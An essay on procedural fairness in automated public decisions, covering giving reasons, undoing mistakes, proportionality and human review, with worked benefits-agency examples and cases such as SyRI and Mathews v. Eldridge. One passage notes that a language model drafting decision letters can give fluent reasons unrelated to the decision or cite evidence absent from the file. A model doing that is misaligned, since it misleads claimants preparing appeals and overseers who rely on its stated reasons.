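# Procedural fairness in automated decisions: giving reasons, undoing mistakes, matching safeguards to stakes, and sending cases to a person

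## What procedural fairness means for automated decisions

Procedural fairness is fairness in how an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from the result. Lawyers in many common-law countries call it natural justice, American lawyers discuss much of it as due process, and philosophers and psychologists usually call it procedural justice. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or shapes so heavily that whoever signs it adds little. If a clerk approves every recommendation on her screen without opening the files, the decisions are still automated.

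Public bodies in many countries have had trouble with automated decisions. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) lists welfare-fraud detection systems in Amsterdam and the UK, a system in Japan that wrongly flagged families for child-abuse investigations, and the denial of food subsidies to poor residents of the Indian state of Telangana.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports that most of the fairness metrics machine-learning researchers have proposed measure distributive fairness, which concerns who gets what. Some researchers have since turned to procedure, but according to the guide, the scholars Xiang and Raji think this work uses "procedural fairness" much more narrowly than lawyers do. They want researchers to examine the system around an algorithm and the way people use it, as well as the algorithm itself. That seems right for benefits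 at least. Someone whose payment stops has to deal with a letter, a deadline, a telephone line and an appeals office, and any of these can be unfair even if the model is excellent.

### Fair results and fair procedures

To illustrate the difference with made-up figures, suppose a benefits agency pays 100,000 people 900 a month. Each year its software flags 4,000 of them as overpaid, 2,800 correctly and 1,200 wrongly. An official could truthfully say either that 30% of flags are wrong or that only 1.2% of recipients are wrongly flagged in a year.

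Suppose the agency stops payments to a man who was in fact overpaid, and gives him no warning, no reason and nobody to write to. The result is fair, since he had no right to the money, but the procedure is unfair. The procedure also puts him in the same position as the 1,200 people who were entitled to their payments but have no way to show it.

A fair procedure can still produce an unfair result. In another case, the agency tells a woman what it suspects, shows her the wage record behind the suspicion and waits for her reply before an officer with no stake in the matter decides. She loses because her employer made a mistake in the record that neither she nor the officer can detect.

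People do not separate procedural from distributive justice as neatly as the examples do. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001), a review of 183 studies of fairness in organisations, cites two workplace studies in which ratings of the two correlated at 0.72 and 0.74.

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) sorted procedures by whether a standard for the right result exists apart from the procedure, and whether any procedure is certain to meet that standard. If a cake should be divided equally and the person who cuts it takes the last piece, he will cut equally to get the largest piece he can. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice, because the procedure always meets the standard. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of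 rules always finds out whether he did. In pure procedural justice, such as gambling, there is no separate standard. No distribution of winnings is correct in advance, and a series of fair bets makes whatever distribution results fair.

Benefits decisions are imperfect in this sense. The law fixes who is entitled to what, so there is a right answer, but decisions can miss it because records arrive late, employers make mistakes and people misremember dates. Credit decisions also have a right answer, but it depends on whether the applicant would repay, which a lender can't know in advance and never learns about the people it turns away. Hiring fits least well because reasonable employers disagree about what makes a good employee, so the standard is partly the employer's own choice. Still, an employer who rejects the most capable applicant because software misread her CV has made a mistake,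 even if the procedure was followed correctly. Hiring comes close to the pure case only when candidates are truly equal, and a lottery would then be an acceptable way to choose between them.

Under this classification, an agency cannot justify a wrong decision with the common defence that its system followed the rules, because that defence works only where no independent right answer exists.

The entry *Procedural justice* (2015) in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* groups the cake and the trial together as "impure" cases, in which the justice of a procedure depends on the justice of its outcomes. Read strictly, this means that a procedure is worth only as much as its accuracy, so a hearing that never changed a result would be worth nothing. One reply is that the agency does not know which 1,200 of its 4,000 flags are wrong, and asking the people concerned is one of the few ways to find out.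 Another is that accuracy is not the only aim. For Rawls, the theory of trials is a search for procedures that serve the truth "consistent with the other ends of the law". Many people also think that someone has a claim to a hearing even when it will change nothing, and measuring accuracy cannot settle whether they are right. The disagreement matters less in practice, because accuracy alone justifies most of the safeguards that an agency might adopt.

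In one respect, the comparison with a trial makes automated errors seem more excusable than they are. Rawls attributes a miscarriage of justice to an unlucky combination of circumstances and to no human fault. But the example agency can predict, before it sends the first letter of the year, that about 1,200 of its flags will be wrong, even though it doesn't know whose. If it makes no provision for these people, it can hardly blame the result on bad luck.

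### The demands of law and psychology

The legal tradition has two old rules of procedural fairness. *Audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side", requires that each party be able to state and defend a case. *Nemo iudex in causa sua* means that nobody may judge their own case. *Procedural Fairness as Stepping Stone for Successful Implementation of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Hoeppner and Samek, 2024) similarly describes procedural fairness in administrative law as mostly a fair-hearing rule and a rule against bias. *An Impact Model of AI on the Principles of Justice* (2020) adds "formal justice" to the two rules, which is the requirement to treat like cases alike.

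Software does well on formal justice. It can apply one rule to 100,000 files in a night and treat the last the same as the first, although if the rule is wrong, it is wrong for everyone. Giving people a hearing is harder for it. Suppose a benefit recipient's March income looks too high because her employer paid January's wages late. If the system has no field for that explanation, she has in effect had no hearing, whatever she wrote on the form.

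The rule against bias is easy to misapply to automated decisions because the software gains nothing from the result, but the agency using it may. Someone at the agency chose how suspicious a file must look before the software flags it. If the agency's budget grows with the money it recovers, the agency is close to being a judge in its own cause.

Psychologists reached similar demands by asking what makes people see a procedure as fair. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who studied disputants' reactions to legal procedures in the 1970s, distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, which meant having the chance and enough time to present one's arguments. According to Colquitt and colleagues' summary, disputants would give up control over the decision as long as they kept control over the process. Researchers have replicated this "voice" effect many times.

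The psychologist Gerald Leventhal (1980), in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, offered a longer list, which organisational researchers still use. In the summary by Colquitt and colleagues, a procedure should meet six criteria:

- it treats people consistently, and stays consistent over time;
- it is free from bias, so that, for instance, the person deciding has no interest in the result;
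- it collects accurate information and uses it;
- it has some mechanism for correcting mistaken decisions;
- it conforms to personal or prevailing standards of ethics;
- it takes account of the opinions of the groups that the decision affects.

These are conditions for people to *perceive* a procedure as fair. Colquitt and colleagues say that their field counts an act as just if most individuals perceive it to be so. Much of the experimental work on algorithms is also about perceived fairness, including the studies that Hoeppner and Samek review. An agency with courteous letters and a pleasant website might be rated as fair and still take money from 1,200 people who were entitled to it. The list is a good set of questions to ask about a procedure, but high ratings from recipients would not prove that the procedure is fair.

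### Four components of a fair automated process

The builder of an automated decision system can design for four properties that cover much of procedural fairness: explainability, reversibility, proportionality and escalation.

Explainability is the ability to give the affected person, and a reviewer, the reasons for a particular decision in a form they can use. It lets the person respond to the decision. For example, a recipient who learns that her file shows two employers in March can reply that one is a former employer who reported late. She would have nothing to reply to if she learned only that her risk score is 0.83. According to research on human decisions, an explanation also helps people judge the procedure. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) draws on this research and suggests, with some caution, that the same reasoning might apply to algorithms.

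Reversibility is how far and how quickly a decision and its effects can be undone, and who bears the burden of undoing them. It matters because any imperfect procedure makes mistakes that somebody has to repair. The example agency can pay a missing 900 within a day of learning of the mistake, but it cannot as easily reimburse the interest on a loan the recipient took out in the meantime, and it cannot give back a flat she has lost.

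Proportionality requires that a measure go no further than its aim justifies and that safeguards increase with the stakes. An agency that withholds a whole month's 900 to recover an overpayment of 50 violates the first requirement. An agency that spends as much staff time on a correction of 20 as on a decision to end someone's only income violates the second. Douglas places proportionality under substantive fairness, the fairness of results, and lists transparency, due process, consistency, human oversight and the right to an explanation under procedure. That placement suits the first requirement, but the second is procedural because it concerns how much checking a case deserves.

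Escalation means passing a case from software to a person with the power to decide it, so that someone able to judge doubtful cases sees them. If the officer who receives the case can only confirm the software's flag or add a note, the software has still made the decision.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers giving reasons, undoing mistakes, matching safeguards to stakes and sending cases to a person, though it scatters them across different principles. UNESCO's General Conference adopted the text in November 2021 and recommended that member states apply it voluntarily. Under the principle on proportionality and avoiding harm, no process in the life of an AI system should exceed what is necessary for a legitimate aim. Another principle covers human oversight. Under the principle on transparency and explainability, people should be able to get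 the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to make submissions to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it.

UNESCO's text uses reversibility to determine when other safeguards apply, rather than making it a separate principle. If a decision has an impact that is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", or may involve life and death, the text states that "final human determination should apply". If an AI application affects someone in a way that is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk, a meaningful explanation should accompany the decision. The principle does not specify how difficult an impact must be to reverse before a person should make the final determination, or how much that person must know about the case.

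Global Partners Digital (2021), an organisation that works on human rights and digital policy, considered the language on human oversight too weak, specifically the sentence saying that life and death decisions should not, as a rule, be ceded to AI systems. It wanted human determination wherever an AI decision may produce legal effects or have serious implications for human rights. The sentence on irreversible decisions covers more than life and death, but still much less than the organisation wanted.

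For the example agency, the two tests could differ by as many as 4,000 cases a year. Stopping a benefit has legal effects, so under the stricter test a person must decide every flagged case before the payment stops. Under UNESCO's wording, the agency could argue that its decisions are easy to reverse because it can always pay the money back, so no person needs to review them. That argument holds only if paying late undoes the harm of a missed payment, which it often will not for someone with no savings.

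Canada's federal government comes closer to combining the four components. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists procedural fairness among its expected results, and its requirements for explanation and human involvement depend on impact levels that partly reflect how reversible a decision's effects are. But neither UNESCO nor the Canadian government presents the four components as a set. The grouping combines requirements that such texts impose separately, and its usefulness depends on how well it covers what older accounts of fairness require.

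### What the four leave out

Measured against Leventhal's list, the coverage is uneven.

| Leventhal's criterion | Component that serves it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | None directly; software supplies much of it | Two officers may decide similar escalated cases differently |
| Freedom from bias | None | Whether the decision-maker gains from the result |
| Accurate information | Explainability and escalation, in part | Whether the agency checks its data before it acts |
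| Correction of mistakes | Reversibility, with help from explainability | Who has to start the correction |
| Ethical standards | Proportionality, in part | Uses that are wrong however careful the procedure, such as social scoring in UNESCO's view |
| Opinions of affected groups | None | Whether anyone asks them |

The four add to the six criteria because one of them, proportionality, helps an agency divide limited staff hours among 4,000 cases, and none of the six does.

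The gap on bias is serious because an agency could have all four components and still be biased. Suppose the example agency gives clear reasons, repays mistakes within a week, checks large cases more carefully than small ones, and sends doubtful ones to an officer with full power to decide. Her annual bonus, however, depends on the money she recovers. The definitions of the four components don't forbid this bonus. Escalation can even make matters worse, since it moves the hardest cases to the one participant with a personal interest in the answer. The rule against bias has to be a separate requirement, and it has to cover the people who set the software's thresholds as well as the officers who review its flags.

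Explainability also leaves out the person's own voice. She learns what she would have to answer, but she gains no right to answer and nobody is obliged to listen. Leventhal's list offers little on this point, since his last criterion concerns the opinions of groups. The individual's claim to speak comes from the hearing rule and from Thibaut and Walker's work on disputants. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) includes a related idea, autonomy, in procedural justice, along with consistency, transparency and perceived legitimacy. Autonomy was a recurring theme among the study's participants, who discussed the lending platform Kiva, but it was largely the autonomy of lenders choosing which loans to fund, which differs considerably from a recipient's chance to contest a decision about her own income.

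UNESCO's provision for submissions to a member of staff fills part of this gap, but it refers to reviewing and correcting a decision, so the person may be heard only after the decision is made. A traditional hearing takes place before the decision. If the agency stops a payment on the first of the month and reads the recipient's reply on the twentieth, she is heard only after nearly three weeks without the money.

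## Does a fast decision have to be less fair?

The recipient whose reply sits unread until the twentieth has no reason to care whether the software spent a tenth of a second or a fortnight on her file. Still, many people distrust automated decisions because they are fast, and with some reason, since people in a hurry do make mistakes. The question is whether speed is itself a defect in a procedure or only a sign that somebody may have skipped a step.

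A plan in Nevada shows why the answer isn't obvious. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the state wanted to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. Software would analyse the hearing transcript and the documents, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would sign or revise the recommendation.

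The claimant keeps her hearing under this plan, and she may get her ruling sooner. But nobody can read a forty-page transcript in five minutes, so the referee would have to trust the software's account of what the claimant said. The department would also investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the software, which gives a busy referee a reason to sign the draft. If claimants lose anything, they lose it because nobody weighs their evidence. They would lose just as much if the software took three hours to write its draft and the referee still had five minutes to read it.

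Fast decisions are appealing because they save staff time. The example agency would need 12,000 hours of staff time a year to spend three hours on each of its 4,000 flags, but about 333 hours to spend five minutes on each.

### Decision, effect and correction

"Speed" can refer to three intervals. The speed of decision is how quickly the agency reaches a conclusion. The speed of effect is how soon that conclusion affects the person, for instance by stopping a payment. The speed of correction is how soon the agency fixes a mistake.

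The example agency wrongly flags 1,200 people each year. Suppose the software flags one of them overnight, the agency stops her next payment, and it discovers the mistake two months later, after she has missed two payments totalling 1,800. If an officer had spent three weeks on her file and reached the same wrong conclusion, she would still have missed two payments, only a little later. But if the agency had kept paying her for a month after the overnight flag while it asked for an explanation, it might have found the mistake before she lost anything. She would also have been much better off if the agency had stopped her payment at once but restored it two days later.

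If all 1,200 mistakes eventually come to light, the agency withholds 1.08 million from people entitled to it for every month that correction takes. That amount does not depend on how quickly the software made the decisions.

Many familiar complaints about fast automated decisions are about how soon the decisions take effect or how they can be corrected. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) describes lenders who install devices that let them disable a borrower's car the moment she misses a payment. Establishing that a payment is missing doesn't take long deliberation. The borrower's complaint is that she has no time to find the money, or to explain, before she loses the car she may need to get to work.

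Susser also discusses a Facebook review system that the *Wall Street Journal* revealed in 2021. When the company's software flagged an ordinary user for breaking the rules, the post could disappear immediately. For politicians, celebrities and other prominent users, Facebook left the post up, at least for a while, and sent the case to better-trained staff. The initial flag could be equally quick for both groups, but only prominent users had a person look at their case before the decision took effect.

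*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. She got the mistake corrected only because one conscientious person looked into the result. A background check that took a week could have made the same mistake. The alarming part is that the correction depended on her luck in finding that person.

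Some complaints do concern the speed of decisions. When Indiana automated its welfare enrolment, it judged its call centres partly on response time but did not make the accuracy of decisions a key measure. According to Virginia Eubanks, whom Susser cites, this gave workers an incentive to close cases prematurely, so the state saved time by leaving work undone.

### Susser's analysis of time

Daniel Susser, who studies the ethics of technology, thinks writers on automated decisions have paid too much attention to a system's inputs and outputs and too little to time. He distinguishes four aspects of time: duration (how long a judgment takes), timing (when the system intervenes in the activity it judges), frequency (how often it judges), and lived time (how all this feels to the people affected).

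In his best example, which concerns duration, someone posts a message online that calls another user a bastard and threatens to kill him. Later posts reveal that the two are friends and that the recipient had lured the sender to a surprise party. Those posts did not exist when the first message appeared, so no moderator, however patient or fluent in slang, could have read them, and neither could any software.

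A fast decision can't take into account decisive facts that arrive later, which undermines the common defence that software takes into account everything a person would, only sooner. The same problem could arise in benefits too. Suppose a self-employed woman's entitlement depends on her income over the whole year, and the agency's software flags her in June because she had a good spring. Nobody knows yet what she will earn by December. The agency can estimate it, but it shouldn't treat the estimate as a finding that it has overpaid her.

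Waiting has limits as a remedy. Friends may never explain why a threat was a joke, because they already know. And if the threat is real, leaving it up while the conversation develops exposes the target to more abuse. Susser accepts that protecting people from abuse is a worthy aim and asks designers to weigh it against the harm of judging too early.

On timing, Susser is mainly concerned with systems that prevent conduct instead of responding to it afterwards. A filter can block a post just before it appears, and lawmakers have proposed cars that won't start if the driver has drunk too much. He borrows a worry about "perfect enforcement" from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. Rules are often badly drafted, and a system that enforces them without exception also enforces the drafting errors. Perfect enforcement also removes a practical check on government, and it can prevent infringements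 that the supposed victim would have been happy to tolerate, such as sharing a song that wins the musician new listeners.

Frequency matters because fast software makes it easy to judge people repeatedly. Credit bureaus once updated scores roughly monthly and now adjust them constantly. For a simple rule, such as whether a person wearing an ankle monitor has left home, frequent checks just make detection more precise. But a judgment about someone's general reliability becomes a different kind of judgment if each new piece of data can lower her score before she has had a chance to make up for a bad week.

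Checking more often can also produce more wrong flags. Suppose the example agency checks all 100,000 recipients once a year and wrongly flags 1.2% of them, or 1,200 people. If it ran the same check every month with the same error rate, it could produce up to 14,400 wrong flags a year, although many would concern the same people with the same faulty records. None of the three speeds measures how often checks are run, so an agency has to track that separately.

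Susser says he can only speculate about how people experience time. He suggests that people need time to understand a judgment before they can learn from it or resist it, and that decisions may seem impossible to contest when they come too quickly and too often.

These four aspects lead him to four effects on what people value in a decision procedure. *Disruption* happens when automation replaces a norm about how long something should take. Americans expect trials to be speedy and legislation to be slow, so they might welcome software that helps lawyers sort documents before a trial but object to software that hurries a bill through Congress. *Re-calibration* changes the balance between competing values, as when Indiana favoured quick answers over correct ones. This can happen without anyone choosing the new balance.

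*Displacement* moves time and effort from one part of the process to another. Social media companies saved effort by automating moderation, then had to build slow and expensive appeals when users demanded a way to contest the errors. The same could happen to the example agency. If it saved two hours of staff time on each of 4,000 flags, it would report a saving of 8,000 hours. But if all 1,200 wrongly flagged people appealed and each appeal took seven hours, the appeals would take 8,400 hours. The agency's accounts would not include the hours that recipients spent on hold and in waiting rooms.

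*Temporal fairness* concerns who is treated quickly and who is treated patiently. Lenders use car-disabling devices mainly with borrowers who have poor credit, while those with better scores get more time to pay. If a system improves with use, the people it judges in its first year also bear more than their share of its mistakes.

Susser says he does not think speed is always bad. His analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often fast systems cause these harms, but it helps identify where a faster process has left something out. The Indiana and Facebook cases also suggest that the people who choose how fast a process runs are rarely harmed by its errors.

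### The case for speed

Delay can be unfair too, and some laws give people a right to a timely decision. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person the right to have their affairs handled "impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time" by EU institutions. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers more countries, requires a hearing within a reasonable time when a court determines someone's civil rights and obligations. The US Constitution guarantees criminal defendants a speedy trial, and Susser observes that Americans accept this limit even though relevant information may be left out as a result.

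The European Court of Human Rights has applied the right to a hearing within a reasonable time to benefits cases. In *Deumeland v. Germany* (1986), a widow had claimed a supplementary pension, arguing that her husband died as a result of an industrial accident. She died before the case ended, so even a careful ruling would have come too late to help her. Her son continued the case, which lasted nearly eleven years in total, and the court found that Germany had violated the Convention.

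A fair process must be timely, so fairness depends partly on speed. But "reasonable time" does not mean "as fast as possible". When the Strasbourg court decides whether a case took too long, it considers how complex the case was, how the parties and the authorities behaved, and what was at stake for the applicant.

Whether a delay hurts someone depends on what they are waiting for. A new applicant who is entitled to 900 a month and waits four months for a decision goes without 3,600 in the meantime. She may get it later as arrears, but during those months she is in the same position as a recipient whose payments the agency wrongly stopped. A slow decision to stop a benefit does the recipient no harm as long as the payments continue. An agency therefore has good reason to automate approvals and let them take effect at once, while allowing more time before it refuses or stops a benefit.

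A slow decision isn't necessarily a careful one. People who decide cases by hand are often inconsistent, and a case may wait eleven weeks before a tired official spends ten minutes on it. It is not obvious why the person affected should prefer that to a fast decision by software.

### Huq's argument against a right to a human decision

Huq makes this point into a general argument. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Huq looks for a justification for such a right when a state uses software to hand out benefits or burdens, and finds none that works in general.

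He first points out that every automated system already involves people, who choose the data and the design and maintain the machines. Every system would therefore satisfy a right to some human involvement, and the right would protect nobody. It is meaningful only if it requires a person to exercise judgment *after* the software has classified the individual.

Huq then considers four reasons for wanting this:

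- **Accuracy.** On tasks that both can do, he thinks the evidence suggests that software often makes fewer mistakes overall. He cites a study of domestic violence cases in which machine-led release decisions could have cut reoffending among those released from 20% to 10%, though he notes that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict individual violence. He also mentions Flint, Michigan, which gave up an effective tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents and went back to human judgment, with a far lower success rate.
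- **Participation and giving reasons.** A person may want to be heard, or may know something that the records lack. Huq doubts that a human official always shows more respect, because being ranked by a powerful stranger in a few minutes can be humiliating. Welfare recipients, who already face stigma, might sometimes prefer a machine.
- **The quality of the state's reasoning.** Some people object that software judges them by statistics about groups. Huq replies that human officials don't always use individual evidence either.
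- **Wider effects on society.** Automation may concentrate power in the state and large companies. Huq shares the concern but doubts that scattered individuals could redress it by demanding human decisions one at a time.

He would limit software to tasks that involve predicting something measurable and require no ethical judgment. For those tasks, he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the tool should not rely on flawed training data and should meet common performance standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports his position and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

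Governments, however, have mostly supported human review. *The right to human decision* (2026) reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United States and others, which together govern most of the world's population, have endorsed some right to have a person review important automated decisions. Many of these endorsements are in ethics guidelines. They show that the idea is popular with governments, but not whether anything justifies it, which is Huq's question.

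In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) dispute the premise that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is persuasive when the decision is whether to waive a debt because someone has just lost a child, but less so when it is whether an employer paid wages in January or March. Huq would also keep software away from ethical judgments, so the two sides may disagree less about particular cases than their papers' titles suggest.

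A better reply, based on the Taylor case, is that accuracy across a population doesn't help someone whose own record is wrong, and that person may be the only one who knows it. Huq takes this seriously but answers that adding a human check to a good system may create more mistakes than it removes. He borrows the phrase "undue process" for safeguards that leave people worse off on the whole.

Human review could make the example agency's system less accurate. Suppose officers review all 4,000 flags. They correctly clear 900 of the 1,200 people who were never overpaid, but they also clear 1,000 of the 2,800 who were. This leaves 300 people wrongly flagged and 1,000 wrongly cleared, so the number of mistakes rises from 1,200 to 1,300.

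It has also spared 900 people the loss of an income they were entitled to. The 1,000 new mistakes cost the agency some money that it could have recovered. The second situation is worse only if a missed overpayment counts as much as a wrongly stopped income, and few people would think so on reflection. We therefore can't decide whether the review was worth having just by counting errors.

As Huq could still argue, software could sometimes take the recipient's explanation into account without an official. If many employers pay late, the designers can add a question about late wages. But they can add questions only for the explanations they thought of, and the recipient may have a different one. A person seems to me hardest to replace in that situation, and this supports a narrower right than the one Huq rejects: a chance to put an unforeseen fact to somebody who can act on it.

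### Explaining and correcting thousands of cases

The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo makes a more optimistic case for automation in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). He argues that American government has been trapped since the railway age because new technologies require expert agencies whose work courts, Congress and the public struggle to understand. Judges who couldn't assess the substance of a decision checked its procedure instead, and the procedures piled up. In one recent case, he says, changing a single number in an air quality standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

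He describes three past "settlements" between the power of agencies and the need to oversee them. He proposes a fourth, which would use AI to make government easier to understand without making it less capable. He thinks this is most promising in high-volume work with fairly definite rules, which includes most benefits decisions.

The Social Security Administration decides millions of disability claims a year, and a rejected claimant often gets little more than a form letter. Caputo thinks software could cheaply write her an individual letter. She would learn from it, for example, that her medical evidence didn't show she was unable to do sedentary work, which jobs the agency believes she could still do, and what evidence she would need for an appeal. No agency could afford to have officials write millions of such letters.

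His argument about correction is even more relevant to speed. If one of several thousand human adjudicators has a peculiar bias, reversing one of her decisions on appeal does little about her other decisions, and she may not change her habits. But if a court orders an agency to fix a fault in shared software, the fix reaches every case the software handles afterwards.

Suppose the software misreads late wages, causing 300 of the example agency's 1,200 wrong flags. One repair could prevent about 300 mistakes next year. If human officers were making the same error, the agency would have to persuade each of them to read wage records differently.

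The same property makes the original fault worse, since the fault also reached every case. Repairing the program doesn't help the 300 people the agency has already flagged. The agency still has to identify them, reopen their cases and pay them back. Caputo acknowledges a version of this problem when he discusses remedies, noting that setting aside every decision made by a faulty system could overwhelm the agency and leave claimants' cases unresolved. An agency that reports how fast it corrected its program, but not how fast it corrected people's cases, may therefore look far more responsive than it is.

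A language model that writes the individual letters can give a fluent reason that had nothing to do with the decision, or cite evidence that isn't in the file. A claimant who prepares her appeal against that reason is wasting her time. In Nevada, likewise, the referee would sign reasons that he may not have worked out himself. Caputo responds that officials also invent justifications after the fact. He would require explanations to cite evidence in the record, and would have agencies test whether the stated factors drive the system's behaviour in similar cases. This is sensible, but the testing takes work, and the letters were attractive in large part because they took little work to produce.

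He says his theory succeeds only if the cost of overseeing these systems grows more slowly than their complexity, and that otherwise it becomes another layer of procedure. This condition is unusually clear for a legal theory, but nobody yet knows whether it holds. For now, his article is better evidence of what software could do for claimants than of what agencies will do with it.

### Whether people judge by the process

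Experiments, some of them fifty years old, suggest that people care a good deal about how an authority reaches a decision, so even a quick, favourable answer may not satisfy them.

Thibaut and Walker's theory of control over the process grew out of laboratory work such as *Reactions of Participants and Observers to Modes of Adjudication* (Walker, LaTour and colleagues, 1974). Students took part in a simulated business competition that led to an accusation of spying and then a trial. In some trials each side had its own lawyer to present its case, and in others a single lawyer acted for both. Students were more satisfied with the procedure when each side had its own lawyer, whether they won or lost.

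Another explanation for that result may be that people like to present their case only because they expect it to improve their chances. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) tested this explanation with 179 undergraduates, who worked towards a performance goal that the experimenter set. Some could give their opinion before he set the goal, some could give it only afterwards, when it could no longer change the goal, and some had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did.

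In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) asked groups in a laboratory to divide goods using an algorithm. Explaining the algorithm's fairness standards did not by itself make people rate it as fairer. Explaining the particular division had mixed effects, because some people liked it less once they could compare their share with others'. Letting the group adjust the division consistently made people see it as fairer. These participants valued control over the outcome, which Thibaut and Walker's disputants had been willing to give up. The settings are very different, though, because friends sharing goods can negotiate in a way that a claimant and an agency cannot.

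In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) gave 267 participants a scenario about a loan application. They varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether she could contest the decision and whether a human oversaw it. Explanations improved ratings of how well the process informed people, and the chance to contest the decision improved ratings of the procedure itself. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. In written comments, some participants saw a tension between involving a human and getting a timely decision.

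This fits the view that people care about what a process lets them do, and it gives little support to the idea that they value human involvement in itself. But participants were rating an imaginary loan, and someone who has lost her income may value talking to a person on the phone much more than they did. Also, finding no effect among 267 people does not prove that there is none.

Like Leventhal's criteria, these experiments concern perceived fairness. In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment, students rated a procedure as fairer when it asked for their views, even though it was too late to use them. An agency might therefore raise its ratings by adding a comment box to the letter that stops a payment, even if nobody read the comments. Another agency might halve its wrong flags by cleaning up its wage data and see no change in its ratings, because people wouldn't know about the mistakes it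 had avoided.

A recipient knows whether anyone asked for her side before her payment stopped, and whether she could understand the letter. If thousands of recipients say that nobody asked them, the agency should believe them. But a recipient cannot tell from her own case that 30% of the flags are wrong, and if she trusts the agency, she may not realise that hers is one of them. To measure the error rate, the agency has to check a sample of its decisions against the facts, including decisions nobody complained about.

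## Matching safeguards to what is at stake

Checking a sample of decisions, writing letters, holding hearings and conducting reviews all take staff time, and no agency has enough to give every case the fullest treatment. This is the practical reason why proportionality requires safeguards to grow with the stakes. Proportionality also requires that a measure go no further than its aim justifies, which would apply even if staff time were unlimited.

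An agency can justify its use of data but deny people a fair process, or do the reverse. It might run a modest, well-justified check of wage records, then stop someone's whole income without warning. Or it might offer every recipient a lawyer and a long hearing about the contents of a database that it should never have built.

### Whether the measure is justified

European courts usually apply three tests. A measure is suitable if it helps to achieve its aim, and necessary if nothing less intrusive would work equally well. It strikes a fair balance if the gain is worth the harm to the people affected.

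Suppose the example agency could find 2,600 of its 2,800 overpaid people by comparing claims with wage records. To find the other 200, it also collects the housing, debt and education records of all 100,000 recipients. The extra records are suitable because they reveal overpayments. They are also necessary on a strict reading, because wage records alone don't find as many. This reading rules out very little, since a less intrusive measure is nearly always slightly less effective. The balancing stage is the first point at which the agency has to say whether finding 200 more overpaid people justifies collecting these records on 100,000 people, or 500 for each additional overpaid person.

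Courts sometimes read it more broadly. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of practically everyone's communications. The court accepted that the records could help police investigate serious crime, but objected that the directive covered people with no connection to any crime. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, cites the case for the principle that large, indiscriminate intrusions on privacy are unlawful unless strictly necessary and proportionate. Under that principle, the example agency would have to explain why it needs debt records for people it has no reason to suspect.

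A Dutch court applied similar reasoning to welfare software in February 2020. The system, SyRI, let public bodies combine records on work, taxes, benefits, housing, education, debts and other matters. It compared the records with a risk model and picked out people for officials to investigate for fraud. Civil-society organisations sued the state, and the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

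The court accepted the aim and agreed that a state may use new technology against fraud. The state argued that a risk report took nothing away from anyone, since officials still had to investigate. The court replied that a report still significantly affected the private life of the person it named.

The legislation did not strike a fair balance. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly because it feared that people would adapt their behaviour to them. It did not automatically tell people that it had processed their records, so they had little chance to object. The judges could not check the model either, and they were concerned that it might disadvantage poor people or immigrants, because the authorities had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods they regarded as problem areas.

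The court objected mostly to missing safeguards, and a law with a more open model and notice to the people affected might have survived. The judgment is therefore not a ban on fraud-detection software, though people sometimes cite it as one. The two demands are connected, because weak safeguards can make an otherwise acceptable measure disproportionate. But strong safeguards can't always make a bad measure acceptable. If the example agency's flags were no better than chance, clear letters and patient officers would not justify using the flags.

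### How much procedure is due

The leading American case on how much procedure a decision requires is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits. Officials reviewed his answers to a questionnaire and reports from a doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended. They gave reasons and invited a reply. He wrote back to disagree, but they stopped his payments. He could have had a full hearing afterwards, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one beforehand. The Supreme Court had given welfare recipients that right in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

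Eldridge lost. The Court said that the procedure due to a person depends on three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguard would cost.

On the private interest, the Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need, so someone who loses them may have other money or be able to claim welfare. On the risk of a mistake, it thought medical reports were more reliable than the evidence in a typical welfare case. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that in the meantime the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

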